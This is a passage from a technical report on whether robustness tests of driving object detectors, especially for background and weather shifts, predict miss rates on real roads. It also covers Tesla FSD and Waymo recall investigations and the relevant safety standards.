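The fit was weaker for wildlife cameras in new locations, where angle, lighting and background change. The line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch. The line did not fit the results for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones.

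If ordinary accuracy predicts so much, a robustness test is useful only for what it adds to that prediction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this addition effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same acc₁. Across 204 ImageNet models, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but not every model trained that way improved.

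Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee a better model. Some of the networks were trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On sets of neighbouring video frames, they scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected from their standard accuracy. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 networks without this training. Similarly, the gap between a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds can shrink because the model does worse on familiar ones.

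#### Reversals inside the average

Some researchers have taken accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. But a correlation over a whole test set can hide the opposite correlation in part of it. Suppose three detectors find 80%, 85% and 90% of cars on the road in a new city, but 60%, 50% and 40% of cars off the road. If one car in ten is off the road, they find 78%, 81.5% and 85% of cars overall. The third detector has the highest overall score but misses the most cars off the road.

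Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which images in existing benchmarks each model labelled correctly, then searched for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Across models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on all the photographs from an unseen wildlife camera, but −0.77 with accuracy on a selected 1,000 of them, about 16% of the set. The selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training photographs, with bobcats in daylight in the middle of the frame.

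A search through thousands of images might produce a reversal by chance, so the researchers calculated the correlations with models they hadn't used in the search. Random selections of images kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The check used new models but the same images, so it shows that these benchmarks contain such groups of images, not how often a camera in use would record similar ones. According to the preprint, the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling. The conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues has only "can be", which seems the better wording.

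R is itself a pooled figure, so a test's pooled average would be the right estimate of R if the test contained the same mixture as the road. Benchmarks rarely have that mixture, though, and better detection of parked cars in the city doesn't make up for a missed pedestrian on a motorway shoulder.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many benchmarks can't reveal whether a model relies on spurious cues. It derives conditions under which a change of dataset exposes this reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line, so they probably leave the spurious cues largely intact. A test set from a new city has this weakness if all its cars are on asphalt, because a detector that relies on asphalt will still do well. The paper recommends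 looking for natural events that break the usual link, such as a pandemic. For driving, images of cars parked in a field at a festival would break the link between cars and asphalt.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that bad labels can also make the correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data nearly inverse. This can happen when models memorise mislabelled examples and the data also contain irrelevant features. Driving datasets may be most exposed to this problem in fog and darkness, where objects are hardest to label.

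### Artificial weather and real weather

Many tests of fog, rain and night use artificial effects, so their carry-over also depends on how well those effects stand in for real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They compared the models' accuracy on artificially altered Cityscapes images with their accuracy on the real bad-weather and night images of ACDC. The last column is the square of the correlation:

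| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy on average, but there are exceptions, and two of them, fog and night, are serious for a vehicle. The standard brightness change makes an image lighter, so, as expected, it matches night poorly. The standard fog change spreads a patchy haze over the image without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

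Accuracy on artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than accuracy on artificial fog did. The correlations may therefore reflect the general quality of the models more than any resemblance between the artificial and real images. A strong segmentation model tends to do well in all conditions, and the correlations don't control for accuracy in clear weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same two sources of images and what appears to be the same analysis.

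Estimating R requires the miss rate itself, so a test that only ranks models correctly isn't enough. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compared synthetic rain from several generators with real rain from the ACDC dataset. One generator, PBR, lowered segmentation accuracy far below its level in real rain because its streaks were unrealistically strong. Two others, Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE, left accuracy closer to its clear-weather level. The same model's results could therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on the rain generator a developer chose.

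Training experiments also suggest that artificial fog lacks something that real fog has. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), training on artificial fog alone did not close the gap to real fog. Detectors trained on artificial fog and then real fog scored at most 1.2 points of mAP higher than detectors trained only on real fog.

Tests on real weather avoid these problems, but the location usually changes along with the weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The detectors' mAP@50 fell by as much as 62.9% at night. BDD100K comes from the United States and ACDC from Switzerland, so the roads, vehicles and cameras changed too, but the researchers attribute the losses solely to the environment. Sakaridis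 and colleagues also took clear-weather photographs on the same Swiss routes. These could separate the effect of weather and darkness from that of the change in dataset, if the photographs had box labels.

Mahin and colleagues also give each detector a Weather Robustness Index, which is its average mAP@50 on ACDC divided by its mAP@50 in clear weather. DETR had the lowest, at 0.69. The index is a poor substitute for R because their test set contains about as many fog images (490) as night images (487), while BDD100K has roughly 400 night images for every fog image. The index also rises if a detector gets worse in clear weather and stays the same on ACDC.

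### A study that would measure carry-over

No published study of driving detectors seems to have compared substitution scores with miss rates on separate road data. Such a comparison would need three sets of images and a few dozen detectors.

One test set could show the same cars, bicycles and pedestrian dummies on a crossing, a road shoulder, a gravel yard and a field, with each combination photographed from matching camera positions in clear air, fog, rain and darkness. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used part of this design for drone detection, rendering identical synthetic scenes in several kinds of weather. Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 points and fog raised it by 12.7, although average precision fell by only 8.1 and 6.2 points and the share of false detections barely changed. Because the scenes were otherwise identical, the weather must have caused the losses. A driving study would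 also need to vary the backgrounds and use real weather.

The crossed images would show whether fog makes a detector more dependent on the background:

[m(unfamiliar, fog) − m(familiar, fog)] − [m(unfamiliar, clear) − m(familiar, clear)]

In the invented example, this difference is (60 − 15) − (6 − 2) = 41 points for A and (20 − 12) − (9 − 3) = 2 points for B. The difference explains much of A's poor performance in fog, and no clear-weather test can estimate it.

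The second set would be composites made from the clear photographs, using the same objects and places. If a composite of a car in a field produces more misses than a real photograph of that car in that field, the extra misses come from the editing.

For the third set, vehicles would record ordinary drives in cities absent from the training data. Annotators would label a random sample of the frames, including the weather and each object's background. This set would supply the weights and each detector's overall miss rate R.

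The researchers could then ask whether the substitution test improves on ordinary accuracy as a predictor, by fitting

R = α + β × (ordinary miss rate) + γ ×

across the detectors. If γ is close to zero, the substitution test adds nothing that an ordinary test doesn't already provide. They should fit the equation on some detectors and check its predictions on others. The average prediction error in percentage points matters as much as the correlation, because a test can rank detectors correctly and still be far off about how much they miss.

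Five detectors would not be enough. Suppose the correlation between test score and road performance comes out at 0.6:

| Number of detectors | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

The detectors should also differ in design and training data, since fifty copies with different random starting weights would perform too similarly to cover the range of scores. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models for one dataset. They kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models for the tissue slides. Training that many large driving detectors is impractical, but a few dozen would at least show whether a test is useful.

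### How many examples a rare pair needs

Existing bad-weather datasets contain too few examples of rare combinations of object, weather and background. *Foggy Driving*, a real fog dataset, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). The ACDC images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night. If a detector finds about half of the 23 buses, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 30% to 70%. If it finds all 22 trucks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 13%. Mahin and colleagues report that buses are the class most sensitive to weather. That may be true, but 23 buses are too few to be sure of it for fog. If one bus in ten stood against an unfamiliar background, the fog images would contain about two such buses.

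The number of test objects needed depends on the size of the effect. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 60% and B's 20% in fog requires only about 20 objects per detector. The same chance of detecting the clear-weather difference between 6% and 9% requires about 1,200 per detector. Testing both detectors on the same objects would usually reduce these numbers.

Estimating a 6% miss rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 540 independent objects. If fog makes up 0.1% of the data, as in BDD100K, and one object in ten has an unfamiliar background, a random sample would need 5.4 million labelled objects to include 540 that are in fog against an unfamiliar background. Objects from the same drive also resemble each other. With ten from each drive and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the estimate would need about 1,500 such objects instead of 540.

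The practical solution is to collect extra rare cases deliberately, then use the weights in R to correct for their overrepresentation. In the invented example, a team could record 400 objects in each of the four situations and estimate the weights separately from ordinary drives, which would need weather and background tags but no detection test. At 20% fog, A's overall miss rate of 5.8% would then have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, assuming independent objects and known weights. Most of that margin would come from familiar backgrounds in clear air, because that situation has the largest weight. The test couldn't reliably tell A from B, because their overall rates differ by only 0.4 points, but it would clearly show A's weakness on unfamiliar backgrounds in fog.

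*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines whether setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover lost detections, with a statistical bound on the expected share of missed objects. This kind of bound holds for new images that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the threshold for fog was set on images of city streets, the bound is not guaranteed to hold in a foggy field.

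### Training to the test

Once a substitution score affects which detector a company buys or approves, developers will train for it. Adding composites to the training data may make a detector rely less on the background, which raises the score and helps on the road. But it can also teach the detector to recognise the traces of cutting and pasting, which raises the score without helping on the road.

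Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on images with swapped backgrounds, but it improved too little on such images to have mastered the test. They altered the training and test images in the same ways, so any larger gain would have needed checking with different backgrounds and another way of blending the edges. Real photographs of objects in unusual places would be a better check, since they have no editing traces for the model to learn.

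Repeated tuning causes a related problem even if no test image enters the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on spurious cues. Accuracy on the validation images used to choose settings overestimated accuracy on the final test, and for some datasets it led to the wrong choice of settings. The smallest groups sometimes had only two validation examples. If a poor model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, it has a 9% chance of getting both right. A developer who tries 50 independent settings then has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gets both right. Rare pairs of object and background are prone to this mistake because a team may have only a handful of images of, for example, cyclists in snow.

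Developers have to fix every setting, including the confidence threshold, before they get access to the road set. The comparison should include detectors trained with and without composites, which are images with substituted backgrounds. If one line relating test score to road miss rate fits both groups, training on composites has improved road performance as well as test scores. If the detectors trained on composites miss more objects on the road than a line fitted to the other detectors predicts, part of their improvement is limited to the test.

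## What is known from vehicles on the road

Missing a pedestrian in one image rarely causes a crash by itself, because the vehicle records many images a second, often carries other sensors, and may already be driving slowly in bad weather. Some of these safeguards work well against a miss caused by the background, but others hardly help.

### From a missed box to a driving error

| Safeguard | Can it correct a miss caused by the background? | What weakens it |
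|---|---|---|
| Other cameras | Rarely, because the background is much the same | Fog, heavy rain and darkness affect them all, but low sun may blind only some |
| Lidar | Often, because it measures shape and distance | Fog, snow, spray and heavy rain |
| Radar | Often for vehicles, less often for a person standing still | Clutter more than weather |
| Maps | Only for fixed things such as signs and lanes | Roadworks, and snow that hides landmarks |
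| Tracking over time | Only after the detector has found the object | Anything that weakens the detector |
| Rules that slow or stop the vehicle | Partly, by giving the detector more time | Bad conditions that the software doesn't recognise |

A second camera adds little because the two viewpoints are close together. If two cameras are one metre apart, each with the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, and a pedestrian is 30 metres away in front of a hedge at 60 metres, the hedge shifts relative to her by 1,000 × (1/30 − 1/60) = 17 pixels between the two images. That is about her width, so there is still hedge behind her. If the same network processes both images, it will probably miss her in both.

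Lidar is more useful because it times the return of laser pulses, so a person in a field and a person on a crossing produce similar clusters of points. However, a network trained to interpret those clusters may still have learned to associate people with pavements, for example. Radar works through fog and darkness, but people reflect radio waves weakly, and the echo of someone standing still is also hard to separate from that of a guardrail.

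How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and the lidar independently misses 5%. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the vehicle misses 0.5% of pedestrians. If the software requires both sensors to detect the pedestrian, it misses 14.5%. Developers still have a reason to require both, because accepting a detection from either sensor means accepting the false alarms of both.

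Fog makes the camera and lidar more likely to fail together. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are in fog, where the camera misses 40% and the lidar 30%. Outside fog, the camera misses 10% and the lidar 5%. If the two sensors' misses are independent within each condition, a vehicle that detects a pedestrian whenever either sensor does will miss 1.65% of all pedestrians. Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates (13% and 7.5%) would give only 0.98%.

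Speed limits for poor visibility do not help when a pedestrian appears against an unusual background on a clear day. The image is sharp and well lit, so the limits do not take effect.

### A pedestrian missed at 15 metres per second

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The camera can first detect her at 50 metres. The vehicle takes half a second to react, covering 7.5 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², covering another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. To stop before reaching her, it has to confirm that she is there while she is still more than 26.25 metres away.

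At ten images a second, the camera takes 16 images in that stretch, the last at 27.5 metres. Let the tracker confirm a pedestrian after three detections, not necessarily in a row. The following three detectors all miss pedestrians in 20% of single images:

| How the misses arise | Pedestrians not confirmed in time |
|---|---|
| Each image has a 20% chance of a miss, independent of the others | About 1 in 77 million |
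| 5% of images on familiar backgrounds, 80% on unfamiliar ones | 7.0% |
| None on familiar backgrounds, all on unfamiliar ones | 20% |

In the last two rows, one pedestrian in five stands against an unfamiliar background. In the middle row, each of these pedestrians has a 35% chance of being detected fewer than three times in 16 images, which amounts to 7.0% of all pedestrians. An ordinary single-image test would give all three detectors the same recall.

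It is unrealistic to treat misses as fully independent, because blur and partial occlusion also last for several images, though they often clear up as the vehicle moves. The background behind a pedestrian standing straight ahead changes little during the approach, so if it caused the miss, that cause remains. The pedestrian grows from 35 to 64 pixels tall in the image, which should help. If she is walking, she covers about two metres during the 1.5-second approach and may pass from a grass verge onto asphalt, where the detector finds her more easily.

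A late detection still reduces the harm. If the tracker confirms her at 20 metres, the vehicle hits her at about 8.7 m/s instead of 15.

Driving more slowly helps a lot unless the system misses the object in every image. At 10 m/s, the same vehicle needs only 13.3 metres to stop and captures 37 images before it must start braking. The 7.0% in the middle row falls to about 0.3%, while the 20% in the last row doesn't change. A lidar could help in both cases if the software can brake without a detection from the camera.

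### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The most closely related public investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of FSD after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA closed that stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

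The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

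The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA also added six recent incidents. Tesla had estimated that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes, and had described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

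In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for video of each crash, with and without the software's annotations. At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one on individual crashes. The analysis was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

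The public documents point to poor visibility, but they can't rule out dependence on the background. Either problem could result in "never detected a lead vehicle", and the two can act together. As the fog example showed, a detector may rely on the background most when the object is hard to make out. A detector that missed a vehicle in glare on an unfamiliar road might have found it in the same glare on a familiar one.

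The distances that NHTSA requested would show how much fog or glare shortens the range of detection, but determining whether visibility or the background caused a missed detection would also require changing the background while keeping the visibility fixed. NHTSA also asked for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Even proof that radar would have prevented a crash wouldn't settle the cause, because radar could detect a vehicle that the camera missed for either reason.

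The crash videos are more promising because an investigator could run the original software on the recorded images, replace the surroundings of the missed vehicle, and add the same glare or haze to the new background. If the software then detected the vehicle, but did not detect it in the repasting control described earlier, the old background would have contributed to the miss. Outsiders can't currently run this test. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn.

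Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. The darkness, the flashing lights and a car standing where cars don't normally stop could each have affected a camera system, alone or together. Digital Trends also reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed that it was active.

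### Robotaxis in floods and closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Its recent recalls include several cases in which the vehicle detected the hazard but responded badly.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the vehicle detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, stating that they may slow but not stop. Because the vehicle detected the water, this was not a simple miss caused by the background or by poor visibility, though the software may have misjudged the depth. The report's field for the cause is blank.

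As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The incident happened in San Antonio after severe weather, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The school-bus recall also concerns what happened after detection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened a query a year later into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

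Another recall, from November 2026, involves an officer directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo obeyed the officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The obstruction was physical, so the background may have played no part. The case shows why a vehicle has to remember an instruction after the person who gave it disappears from view.

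Among these recalls, a background effect is most likely in the construction-zone cases. Waymo vehicles entered closed motorway sections near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and seven vehicles drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to the recall filing, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

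Failing to recognise the zone could mean that the detector missed cones in an unusual place, or that it found every cone but the software didn't infer that the lane was closed. The "and/or" leaves open whether recognition failed at all. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an amended filing from July, describes the risk as driving at speed in such a zone, which doesn't settle the question either.

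Waymo resumed motorway service in the summer (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo from its motorways, and the company stopped motorway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a final remedy. The earlier fix evidently didn't cover every kind of closure, but the public accounts don't show whether detection or planning was at fault.

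NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an older recall of 1,212 vehicles, which followed minor crashes with obstacles in the road. A missed detection or a poor choice of path could have caused these crashes.

Overall crash rates can't separate these causes either. According to Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles, cited by the Los Angeles Times, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that is right, missed detections of any kind rarely lead to such crashes where Waymo operates. The cameras may seldom miss pedestrians against unfamiliar backgrounds, or lidar, radar and cautious driving may compensate when they do.

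Vehicles can also use too little context. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree beside a closed road. The Mobileye 630 PRO, a production camera that warns drivers, detected them as real signs. A detector that ignored the background entirely could make the same mistake.

### Where substitution tests fit in safety assurance

Safety assurance starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. Narrowing this domain is a quick remedy when the danger can be predicted from the location or weather forecast, as with Waymo's flooded roads. It works less well for objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. Pedestrians are unusual on motorway shoulders, for example, but every motorway has a shoulder, so excluding that background would mean excluding motorways.

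ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking down. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that sets off such a hazard. A background that makes a detector miss pedestrians fits this definition well. Developers have to test the triggering conditions they know, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to the AI components of road vehicles and adds requirements for training data, testing and monitoring after release. Developers could use an association table to help analyze the data and a substitution test as part of the testing.

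The United Nations rules apply to whole vehicles. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. Under it, manufacturers must describe how the system handles conditions that shorten its detection range, for example by slowing down. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It would rely on a documented safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports of incidents on the road. The UN regulations don't bind manufacturers in the United States, where the Tesla and Waymo incidents happened and where companies certify their own vehicles.

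None of these standards and rules appears to require a background-substitution test or to limit how far a detector may depend on the background. Their general requirements are broad enough to cover the problem, but a manufacturer has to identify it first. A substitution test can reveal the problem with little effort, and can check whether a fix worked. It can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how often vehicles encounter each background.

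A useful requirement would cover the whole approach to an object instead of single images. For the vehicle in the example above, a manufacturer could require that on each listed background, in dry daylight at 15 m/s, the system confirms more than 999 in 1,000 pedestrians before they are 26.25 metres away. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent pedestrians per background, all confirmed by that distance. The test would need video composites, since still images can't show whether a miss lasts from one frame to the next.
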